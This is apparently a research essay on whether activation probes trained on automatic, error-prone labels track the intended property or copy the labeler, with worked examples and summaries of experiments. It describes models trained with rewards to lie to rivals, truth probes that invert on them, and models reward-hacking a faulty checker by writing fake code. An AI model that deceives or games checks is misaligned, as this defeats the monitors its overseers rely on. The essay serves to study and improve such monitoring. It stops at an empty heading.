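# Does a probe trained on heuristic labels find the underlying property or copy the labeler?

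## Probes, heuristic labels and the two possible outcomes

At every layer, a language model computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one) in the text it processes. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to score some property of the text, such as whether an answer is false or a request dangerous. Researchers train the probe on labeled examples without changing the model's weights. Since the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time.

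The labels often come from an automatic source that makes mistakes. A probe trained on them may track the property its designers care about, or it may learn to reproduce the source's labels, including the mistakes. In the second case, the probe can still score very well on every test that uses labels from the same source.

### How a linear probe works

Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. This gives the score w·h + b, where w is the vector of weights. w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an example lies along it. Linear probes are small. For a model with seven billion parameters, the single-layer probe that Wu and Wei use has 3,584 weights.

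There are two usual ways to find w. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and chooses w and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label, 1 or 0. Most people add a penalty on large weights. The other method, difference in means, needs no optimization. It sets w to the average activation of the examples labeled 1 minus the average activation of those labeled 0. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses it to predict whether a model's attempt at a problem will pass or fail. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, cite earlier work in which this cruder method generalized better to data unlike the training data.

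In both methods y is whatever label the training set happens to contain. The true state of the example appears in neither formula.

### Where the labels come from

The target property is the property that the labels are meant to mark. A labeler is anything that assigns labels automatically, such as a keyword rule, a smaller model, or a language model acting as judge. The labels it assigns are heuristic labels, which correlate with the target property but are sometimes wrong.

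People use labelers mainly because of cost. Wu and Wei point out that every new model needs a new probe and every new kind of harm needs new labels, and their own experiments run to a million labels per task. But Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found useful performance with 128 to 256 labeled examples, few enough to label by hand. They still automated the labeling because human annotation at scale is expensive and automated scoring is common practice in their field.

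Srey and colleagues compare three labelers on short factual questions: ROUGE, a rule that counts words shared with a reference answer; AlignScore, a small model that scores whether one text supports another; and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels scored highest, but the judge also supplied the study's default ground truth, so some of that advantage may be agreement with the judge. They advise reading their results as agreement with the chosen annotation protocol.

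*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that flags invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. Its labels come from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web and marked each entity as supported or not. A person who independently labeled 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84%, with a margin of error of about ten points. The researchers also planted 904 factual errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe scored 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that labeling noise affects both the training and evaluation data, so this score could come from a probe that detects fabrication or from one that has partly learned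 what Claude tends to flag.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the training examples and to label both the training and evaluation sets as high or low stakes. Taking more care than most, the team had GPT-4o rate each example's stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10, then dropped everything with middling stakes (4 to 7) or confidence below 8. They also removed training examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial", and checked samples of the evaluation labels by hand, with high agreement. These steps probably lowered the error rate, but the filter also removed borderline cases from the evaluation sets, where GPT-4o was most likely to be wrong and where a probe that imitates GPT-4o would have been easiest to detect.

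### Recovery, copying and what else can happen

Recovery means that the probe follows the target property even where the labeler is wrong, while copying means that it reproduces the labeler's systematic errors on new examples. Chance errors don't count, because no probe can repeat them on new examples. Telling the two outcomes apart requires trusted labels, which someone has checked well enough to treat as ground truth. A recovering probe and a copying probe give different outputs only on the labeler-error set, which consists of the held-out examples where the heuristic and trusted labels differ.

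Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), before most of these probes existed. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A second component, the reporter, reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on their own answers, hoping to get a "direct translator" that puts the information in the AI's internal state into human terms. The reporter may instead become a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. It would still report that the diamond is safe after a thief had tampered with the camera. If people label any example wrongly, training favors the simulator, because only the simulator matches the wrong label. If they label every example correctly, both have the same training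 loss, and the outcome depends on which one the learning procedure tends to produce. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this kind of tie in truth probes "perfect aliasing".

Christiano and colleagues write that in some sense their problem requires no systematic error, but that a learning procedure already leaning towards the honest reporter would tolerate a little. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough for training, it could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Claude's error rates in the checks above are closer to one in six. By that standard, most heuristic labels would contain far too many errors to use.

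I do not think the standard carries over, because the argument is about the worst case and a reporter powerful enough to model a person's reasoning.

A linear probe can copy a habit of the labeler only if the activations already represent it as a direction or a combination of directions. They very likely represent the length of an answer this way. They don't represent which web pages Claude happened to find, so the probe can copy errors from a failed search only to the extent that something in the text, such as an obscure name, predicts them. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) raises the same two possibilities for a large model trained on a small model's labels, which may imitate the small model's errors or follow the intent behind the labels.

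A probe can also fit the training data in ways other than these two. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that many reporters could answer every training question correctly without being the translator or the human simulator. For probes, the most likely alternative is a third feature that neither the labeler nor the designer had in mind. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gives evidence that some earlier lie-detector probes respond to whether a model is complying with its instructions, which correlated with telling the truth in their training data. Probes may also respond to style. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) used a language model to expand a small set of real spam emails. Doubling the number of emails improved the probes, but increasing it ten or twenty times made them worse, and the researchers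 suspect the probes overfit to the style of the generated text.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong such a feature can be. They tried to separate true political statements from false ones with probes and prompts, giving most of the methods no labels for the task. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual correctness. Heuristic labels would presumably have made those probes track truth somewhat better, so the result is little evidence of how often probes learn a third feature when labels are available.

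The remaining outcome is a mixture, in which the probe follows the target property but also gives some weight to patterns specific to the labeler. Since a linear probe adds up contributions from many directions, we should expect some mixture by default.

### A worked example

Suppose a language model gives 1,000 answers, of which 500 contain a factual error and 200 are long, and errors are equally common in long and short answers. That makes 400 short wrong answers, 400 short correct ones, 100 long wrong ones and 100 long correct ones. The labeler flags every answer that is wrong or long. It therefore mislabels the 100 long correct answers and is 90% accurate.

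A copying probe flags the same 600 answers as the labeler, so it agrees with the heuristic labels 100% of the time but is 90% accurate. A recovering probe flags only the 500 wrong answers, so it agrees with the labels 90% of the time but is 100% accurate. Measuring accuracy against held-out heuristic labels would therefore put the copying probe ten points ahead, even though it is ten points less accurate.

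Researchers routinely use held-out labels to choose a layer or decide when to stop training. Srey and colleagues, for instance, stop based on performance on validation data. If the validation labels are heuristic, these choices favor the copier, just as the final score does. Only the labeler-error set, the 100 long correct answers, separates the two probes.

### Measuring the difference

The most direct measure is agreement with the labeler, split by whether the labeler is right or wrong. Write ε for the labeler's error rate, r for the probe's agreement with it where it is right, and c for the agreement where it is wrong. For a yes-or-no property,

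agreement with the labels = (1 − ε)r + εc

accuracy = (1 − ε)r + ε(1 − c)

The second figure minus the first is ε(1 − 2c). When the labeler is rarely wrong, ε is small and the two figures are close whatever the probe has learned, so c has to be measured separately.

A second measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), takes the weak labeler's performance as the floor and that of a student trained on true labels as the ceiling:

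PGR = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the example, the floor is 90% and the ceiling can be set at 100%. The table adds two probes. The mixed probe flags all the wrong answers and half of the long correct ones. The other follows a third feature, such as the model's uncertainty. This feature is present in 400 of the 500 wrong answers and 50 of the 500 correct ones, regardless of length.

| Probe | Agreement with labels | Accuracy | Agreement where labeler is right (r) | Agreement where labeler is wrong (c) | PGR |
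|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Recovering | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Mixed | 95% | 95% | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Third feature | 77% | 85% | 84% | 10% | −0.5 |

The hesitation probe repeats only a tenth of the labeler's mistakes, so on the labeler-error set alone it would look like a slightly noisy case of recovery. Its low agreement with the labeler where the labeler is right shows that it isn't. PGR can also mislead, because it divides by the gap between floor and ceiling, which can be small. Mallen and colleagues compute PGR from ranking scores instead of accuracies, and on their dataset about capital cities the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. The PGR values on that dataset ranged from −0.93 down to −8.43, mostly because the denominator was so small.

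The ranking score is AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Most probe studies report AUROC because it does not depend on the cutoff for flagging an example, but this independence is also a drawback when testing whether a probe has recovered the property or copied the labeler.

Suppose each activation vector in the example holds only two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the answer is long and 0 otherwise. The 600 flagged answers average (0.83, 0.33) and the 400 unflagged ones average (0, 0), so difference in means gives w = (0.83, 0.33). Short correct answers then score 0, long correct ones 0.33, short wrong ones 0.83 and long wrong ones 1.17. This ranking has an AUROC of 1 against both the truth and the heuristic labels. The probe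 recovers the property perfectly with a cutoff of 0.5 and copies the labeler perfectly with a cutoff of 0.2. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights learns to copy the labeler, because some weights reproduce every label and the loss keeps falling as training approaches them.

The result also depends on salience, meaning how strongly a feature shows in the activations. If length counts as 2 instead of 1, difference in means gives long correct answers a score of 1.33, above the 0.83 of short wrong answers, and no cutoff recovers the property. The AUROC against the truth falls to 0.84, while the AUROC against the heuristic labels stays at 1.

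Mallen and colleagues avoid this problem by computing AUROC only on examples where two sets of labels disagree. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". On the examples where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe's ranking fully matches Alice's labels, and 0 means that it fully matches Bob's. The method requires disagreements in both directions. In the worked example, every labeler error is a correct answer flagged as wrong, so the set of errors contains no wrong answers to rank them against. The usable measure there is c, the share of the labeler's mistakes that the probe repeats.

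## Random errors and patterned errors

Which examples a labeler gets wrong matters more than how often it is wrong. If two labelers are both 80% accurate, a probe trained on one may be nearly perfect while a probe trained on the other barely improves on its labels. Patterned errors are predictable from the input, as when a judge wrongly rejects long answers. A probe can learn these errors and repeat them on new examples, but it can't do this with random errors, because nothing in the input predicts them.

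*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives the usual names for three types of label noise. Errors are "completely at random" when every example has the same chance of a wrong label, "at random" when that chance depends on the true label, and "not at random" when it also depends on the example's features.

### What label errors do to the best possible probe

An ideal probe would have unlimited training data and no restriction on the shape of its boundary. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, given its activations. If trained on true labels, this probe would output p and flag the answer when p is above 0.5.

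Now suppose the labeler flips every label with the same probability r. An answer can get the label "wrong" because it is wrong and the label survived, or because it is correct and the label flipped. The probability of that label is

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r

and the ideal probe now outputs q. If r is below 0.5, q rises whenever p rises, so the ranking of the answers stays the same. When p is 0.5, q is 0.5 too, so the boundary doesn't move either. The probe just becomes less confident. With r = 0.2, for instance, an output of 0.9 falls to 0.74.

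Real probes are usually linear and may be unable to express the ideal boundary. Random flips also do little harm in that case, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Suppose each label is flipped with probability r, where r < 1/2. A classifier with true error rate R disagrees with the flipped labels with probability r where it is right and 1 − r where it is wrong, so its overall disagreement rate is r + (1 − 2r)R. This rate grows with R, so the classifier that fits the flipped labels best is, on average, still the one with the fewest true errors.

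Training on randomly flipped labels takes more data. If a fraction r of the labels is flipped, the differences between good and bad classifiers shrink by a factor of 1 − 2r, and smaller differences are harder to distinguish from chance variation. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) cites the classical result that the sample size needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2r)². By that rule, flipping 20% of labels requires about 2.8 times as many, and flipping 40% requires 25 times as many.

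Random label flips shorten the difference-in-means vector but leave its direction exactly the same. They turn the group labeled "wrong" into a mixture of wrong and correct answers, so its average activation lies on the line between the two true averages. The same is true of the group labeled "correct", so the difference between the two group averages still points in the original direction. Logistic regression minimizes a smooth stand-in for the number of errors, so flips can change its direction slightly when no linear probe fits the true probabilities.

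Many labelers miss one class more often than they wrongly flag the other. Write m for the share of wrong answers that the labeler misses and a for the share of correct answers that it flags. Then

q = (1 − m − a)p + a

The ranking stays the same as long as m + a is below 1, but q now reaches 0.5 at p = (0.5 − a)/(1 − m − a). If a labeler misses 40% of wrong answers and never flags a correct one, the probe flags only answers that are at least 83% likely to be wrong. Changing the cutoff fully corrects this. In the check by Obeso and colleagues, Claude missed 19% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. If those mistakes depended only on whether the entity was altered, the boundary would rise only slightly, from 0.50 to less than 0.53.

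When the error rate depends on the input, m and a vary from answer to answer, which can change the ranking. The table shows the ideal probe's output for four answers under three labelers.

| Answer | True probability of being wrong | Labeler flips 20% of all labels | Labeler misses 40% of wrong answers | Labeler flags 60% of correct long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
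| Short | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Long | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Short | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the long answer, which is probably correct, overtakes a short one that is probably wrong. No cutoff can undo that.

Some errors that depend on the input do less harm. Suppose the labeler flips both classes at the same rate r, which varies by input but stays below 0.5. Then q − 0.5 = (1 − 2r)(p − 0.5), so q is always on the same side of 0.5 as p. A judge that guesses more on hard questions would therefore change the ranking but not the ideal boundary. A linear probe's boundary could still shift, because the probe may have to accept mistakes on one group of answers to avoid mistakes on another, and the noisier group then carries less weight.

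When a labeler always gives the same output for the same input, as a keyword rule does and a language model can, each of its mistakes has a cause. Such mistakes are random only in the sense that the activations contain nothing that predicts them, as when one of Claude's web searches fails by chance. The same labels can therefore contain random errors for one model's probe and patterned errors for another's.

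### The argument for copying

There is a short argument that copying is the expected result of training on heuristic labels:

1. The probe can express the labeler's rule from the activations.
2. Labeled examples are plentiful.
3. Training picks the probe that makes the fewest errors against the labels.

The trained probe therefore copies the labeler. Only a probe that copies the labeler matches every label, and with enough examples, any other probe's disagreements with the labels show up in training. This argument does not depend on the target property.

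The argument is valid, so the remaining question is whether its premises are true. The first premise holds for the labeler in the earlier worked example, which flags every answer that is wrong or long. Let x₁ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and let x₂ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The score x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is positive for every answer except the short correct ones, so a linear probe can express the rule.

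Now take a labeler that judges short answers correctly and flips the label of every long one. It flags short wrong answers and long correct ones, which is an exclusive-or of the two features. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b would have to satisfy four conditions:

- short and correct: b < 0
- short and wrong: w₁ + b > 0
- long and correct: w₂ + b > 0
- long and wrong: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

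Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so no linear probe on these two features can copy the labeler.

In the worked example, this labeler mislabels the 200 long answers out of 1,000, so it is 80% accurate. The answers it flags average (0.8, 0.2) and the others average (0.2, 0.2). Difference in means gives w = (0.6, 0), which ignores length and ranks every wrong answer above every correct one. Logistic regression also puts no weight on length. Both methods recover the property perfectly, even though every labeling mistake is predictable from the answer's length.

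The probe can still copy the exclusive-or if the activations also contain a direction for "long and wrong", because the exclusive-or is then a weighted sum, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. An activation vector has thousands of entries and may well represent some combinations like this, so the first premise has to be tested for each labeler and each model.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state this generally for linear probes fitted by least squares. They split the labeler's error into a part that a linear function of the activations can reproduce and a part that it can't. With unlimited data, the probe inherits all of the first part and none of the second. By their formula, the probe inherits 60% of the squared error of the "wrong or long" labeler and 20% of that of the flipping labeler, and the inherited 20% only scales the probe's scores down. A labeler's accuracy therefore doesn't determine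 how much of its error a probe will inherit. In an example from Li and Cai, the labelers' average squared error is 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

The second premise is that data is plentiful, but the amount varies a lot in practice. Srey and colleagues trained useful probes on 128 to 256 labels. If a tenth of those are wrong, the probe has only about 13 to 26 mistakes from which to learn a pattern. A linear probe with thousands of weights can usually fit any labels on so few examples, so it may memorize the mistakes, even random ones. Memorizing them lowers its accuracy but doesn't make it repeat the labeler's errors on new examples, as copying would. Wu and Wei used a million labels per task, so a pattern affecting a tenth of them would supply 100,000 consistent examples.

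More labels can therefore make a probe worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear student trained only on the predictions of a linear teacher. The student beats the teacher only with an intermediate number of teacher-labeled examples. With too few, it learns too little, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's errors. They cite a large study of language-model distillation in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

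Taken literally, the third premise is false for the usual ways of training a probe. With the flipping labeler, a probe that flags "wrong or long" agrees with 90% of the labels, while the recovering probe agrees with 80%. A method that counted errors would select the "wrong or long" probe, which is only 90% accurate on the underlying property. Logistic regression and difference in means don't count errors, which helps them recover the property here but not in general. With the original "wrong or long" labeler, for example, logistic regression without a penalty learns to copy the labeler.

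Penalties on large weights and early stopping also keep training from fitting the labels exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a small neural network that learns from a linear one. When data are abundant, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long can then make it worse. Agreement with the heuristic labels can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising as the student copies them. Penalties don't always help either. When OpenAI fine-tuned large models on a small model's labels, heavier weight penalties and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought no significant improvement. The large models in that study were bad at imitating the small one even without these changes, so penalties might help more where imitation is easy.

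### Experiments that hold the error rate fixed

The clearest test of the argument is in an appendix to the same 2023 study, where OpenAI compared labelers that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. The researchers used SciQ, a set of science questions where the task is to say whether a proposed answer is correct, and took activations from a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family. Each labeler was a linear probe that used only the first k entries of the activation vector. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce any labeler exactly by setting its remaining weights to zero. The researchers trained the labelers on 10,000 examples with true labels, then had them label another 13,000 for the students, which were logistic regressions with a light penalty on large weights.

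The students were hardly more accurate than their labelers. On test examples, they agreed with the labeler much more often than the labeler was right. This is a sign of copying, because a perfectly accurate student would agree with the labeler exactly as often as the labeler is right. Agreement stayed below 100%, which the researchers attributed to limited data and the penalty.

They next replaced the labelers' mistakes with random flips of the true labels, at the same error rates. The students became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added various amounts of random noise to the labels from the labeler that read 300 entries. The students' accuracy was close to that labeler's accuracy before the noise. Training had removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones, even though both were in the same set of labels.

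This result matches the derivations closely, but the experiment was built to satisfy the first premise. A keyword rule or a judge from another company doesn't take a subset of the student's own activations as input. The experiment therefore shows what happens when imitation is easy, without measuring how easy it usually is.

A second set of experiments in the appendix used fine-tuning, where training changes the whole network. Starting from true labels, the researchers flipped just enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak model. They chose which labels to flip in several ways:

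- at random
- on the longest examples
- on the shortest examples
- on those where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- on those where that model was most confidently correct

The weak model's labels, labels with random flips, and labels with errors on the longest examples were equally accurate, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) and how training progressed differed greatly among them. With random flips, students often kept improving to the end. With the weak model's labels, they often improved at first and then began to learn its mistakes. With errors on the longest examples, they learned the mistakes much faster.

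Flipping the labels of the longest examples makes each label an exclusive-or of the true label and length, which a linear probe on those two features can't express. A fine-tuned network can learn a new feature for this combination, but a probe can only use one already present in the activations. The fine-tuning result therefore probably overstates how readily a probe would copy that labeler. For labels from ordinary weak models, though, OpenAI found that linear probes and fine-tuned models followed similar trends.

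In the last experiment, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak model's label. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. An extra training term that favors the student's own confident predictions had raised PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but with the label in the prompt, PGR reached only 0.046. A probe could similarly learn to copy the labeler if its input text contains traces of the labeler's decision, such as a refusal message triggered by the same keyword filter that supplied the labels.

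Later experiments with newer models support the main finding and add an exception. Xu and colleagues had BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, label 50,000 images of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not, and it got 27.2% wrong. Image networks trained on these labels, plus 10 to 1,000 trusted ones, scored AUROCs of 0.841 to 0.854. When the same share of labels was flipped at random instead, the networks scored 0.938 to 0.958. The gap was usually larger for skin lesions, reaching 0.195.

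On chest X-rays the result reversed, and BiomedCLIP's labels beat random flips by 0.027 to 0.044. Each X-ray had 15 separate labels, most of them for rare conditions. If a condition affects 100 of 5,000 patients, flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 72 true positives among nearly 1,400 false ones. BiomedCLIP only judged whether an X-ray looked abnormal in general, but that is still evidence about most of the conditions. The reversal is consistent with the derivation above, where random flips preserve the ranking given unlimited data. With 5,000 labels and rare positives, there was far too little data for the flips to average out.

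In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a text model that routes messages to one of several options, such as the right support department. Its accuracy with clean labels was 86.9%. Replacing 20% of the labels with random alternatives lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing 20% with the option that the model most easily confuses with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, another finding suggests that real labelers tend to make the more harmful kind of mistake. When a second language model disagreed with the reference label on which option to choose, it chose the confusable option in 16 of 33 cases.

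Random and patterned errors can also have different effects in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Random mistakes slowed learning but barely changed the final result. A checker that rejected correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", performance collapsed to almost nothing, as the models began writing fake code with made-up results. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

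*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, concludes that the harm from an error depends less on its rate than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. For probes, only the ability to reproduce the error matters, because their training set is fixed. A model in reinforcement learning produces its own training examples, so it can drift toward the checker's blind spots. We should therefore expect a rare patterned error to harm probes less than it harmed these models. In the experiments here, only OpenAI trained linear probes on a language model's activations.

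### Retraining on the probe's own predictions

A probe that is more accurate than its labels can be used to relabel the training set and train again. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can help when the errors are independent random flips and a linear boundary separates the true classes with a margin. The classifier it studies is close to difference in means. The first round of training averages out many of the flips, especially for examples far from the boundary, so the predicted labels are more accurate than the original ones. In one simulation with widely separated classes, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67%, but it didn't help when the classes were poorly separated and the noise was the same. The proof also requires a flip rate fairly close to 50% and a training set of intermediate size,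 presumably because the first round leaves little to correct when the set is very large.

Das and colleagues also tried keeping only the examples where the prediction matches the given label. This raised accuracy by 6.4 points for an image classifier and by 11.7 points for a small language model that sorted news stories. In both cases the label errors were random by design, because the labels were scrambled to protect people's privacy.

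Retraining does not remove errors that the first probe has already copied. With the "wrong or long" labeler, a copying probe predicts exactly the labels it trained on, so the second round starts from the same data. The mixed probe from the earlier table, which flags all the wrong answers and half of the long correct ones, reduces the errors from 100 to 50. But a linear probe produced these 50 errors, so the next linear probe can reproduce all of them. Keeping only the examples where prediction and label match leaves 950, including the same 50 errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, showing that a student trained on biased weak labels does not converge on the target however much data it gets, and that refining the labels first also fails.

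Filtering can even remove the evidence that would have corrected the probe. Suppose the labeler flags only 90 of the 100 long correct answers and labels the other ten correctly. Those ten are the only training examples showing that a long answer can be acceptable. A first probe that has learned to flag long answers disagrees with all ten labels, so the filter discards them as probable mistakes.

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, observed this with images. In their example, nearly every camel in a dataset stands in a desert, so a network can recognize camels by the sand. Methods for removing label errors usually discard the examples that are hard for a network to learn. On data with almost 5,000 wrong labels, these methods removed nearly all the mislabeled images, but they also removed rare, correctly labeled ones like a camel in a forest. When the researchers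 gave the rare images 50 times their normal weight, the methods could keep them and still remove the mislabeled ones. But this weighting required knowing in advance which images went against the pattern.

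## When the property and a shortcut agree on the training data

Even when every label is correct, a probe may have learned a shortcut instead of the target property. A shortcut is another feature that helps predict the labels, such as the length or style of an answer. If the shortcut and the property agree on every training example, a probe that follows either one fits the labels perfectly.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes an early example. Researchers trained a probe to tell professions apart using correctly labeled biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On biographies without that link, the probe was 63% accurate, while a probe trained on unbiased biographies reached 93%. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports more generally that concept probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept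 but aren't necessary for it.

Automatic labelers can create this situation even when all their labels are correct. If a judge labels only the clearest cases, for example, the correct answers in the training set may all be short and the incorrect ones all long, so length predicts the labels as well as correctness does.

### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, studies complete agreement between a property and a shortcut in a simple game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the user also gives a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters change on every trial, so no letter has a fixed meaning.

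Each trial has four labels. The table shows them for a secret bit of 1 and the code above.

| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter is alphabetically first (0) or second (1) | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The bit the model does report | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

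Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model should be honest. The truth and the prescribed answer are always the same bit on those trials, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe would be trained on the same activations and labels and end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The ally trials can't show which of the two the probe measures.

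The two interpretations predict opposite rankings on rival trials. If the probe scores a rival trial where the bit is 1 above one where the bit is 0, it ranks the pair correctly for truth but wrongly for the prescribed answer, because the prescribed answers are 0 and 1 respectively. The same reversal applies to every such pair, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer sum to one on these trials.

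If a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.1 for truth on a deceptive model, it has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer, and reversing its scores would rank the truth well. A score below 0.5 is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu cites two published deception studies with AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused either result.

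### What the ally-trained probes learned

Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked those trials almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the truth as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them.

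The table shows the final-layer results for this model and five others.

| Model | Source of the lying | Lies to rivals | Truth AUROC, trained on ally trials | Truth AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Revised rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
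| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the ally-trained probe still tracks the truth. These models had learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were lies. The truth and the prescribed answer were identical on ally trials for all six models, so the labels can't explain why some probes reversed and others didn't.

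Whether the probe generalizes to rival trials also depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials correctly through layer 16 of 42 and began to fail around layers 24 to 26. Ally trials could not have revealed this change, because both interpretations fit them equally well at every layer.

The training prompts can also change the outcome. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials with the reference wording and kept it fixed, and also trained a new probe for each of the other fourteen wordings. On rival trials, the fixed probe's AUROC for truth ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the new probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one wording, ordinary validation would have rated the fixed and new probes equally good, since both were 100% accurate on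 held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080.

Keeping a probe fixed isn't always safer than training a new one. In another version of the game, the prompt doesn't state the bit, so the model has to work it out by comparing two numbers. Probes trained on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 in this version, while newly trained probes reached 1.000.

One limit Jayabahu lists is that training on both kinds of trial used about 700 examples, against about 350 for ally trials alone, with no comparison at equal numbers. The improvement in AUROC from 0.006 to 1.000 therefore can't be credited entirely to separating the two labels. Still, a shortage of data probably didn't cause the reversal. Too few examples would make the ranking noisy and pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not 0, and extra ally trials would contain the same ambiguity.

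A bigger limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. When an instructed Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it read something the model had computed. In a repeat of that test, the ally-trained probe fell to 0.374, but the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials. No model learned to deceive rivals reliably about an inferred bit. Training on both kinds of trial also requires labeled examples of deception, which may not be available for a model that has never been caught lying.

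### How salience decides

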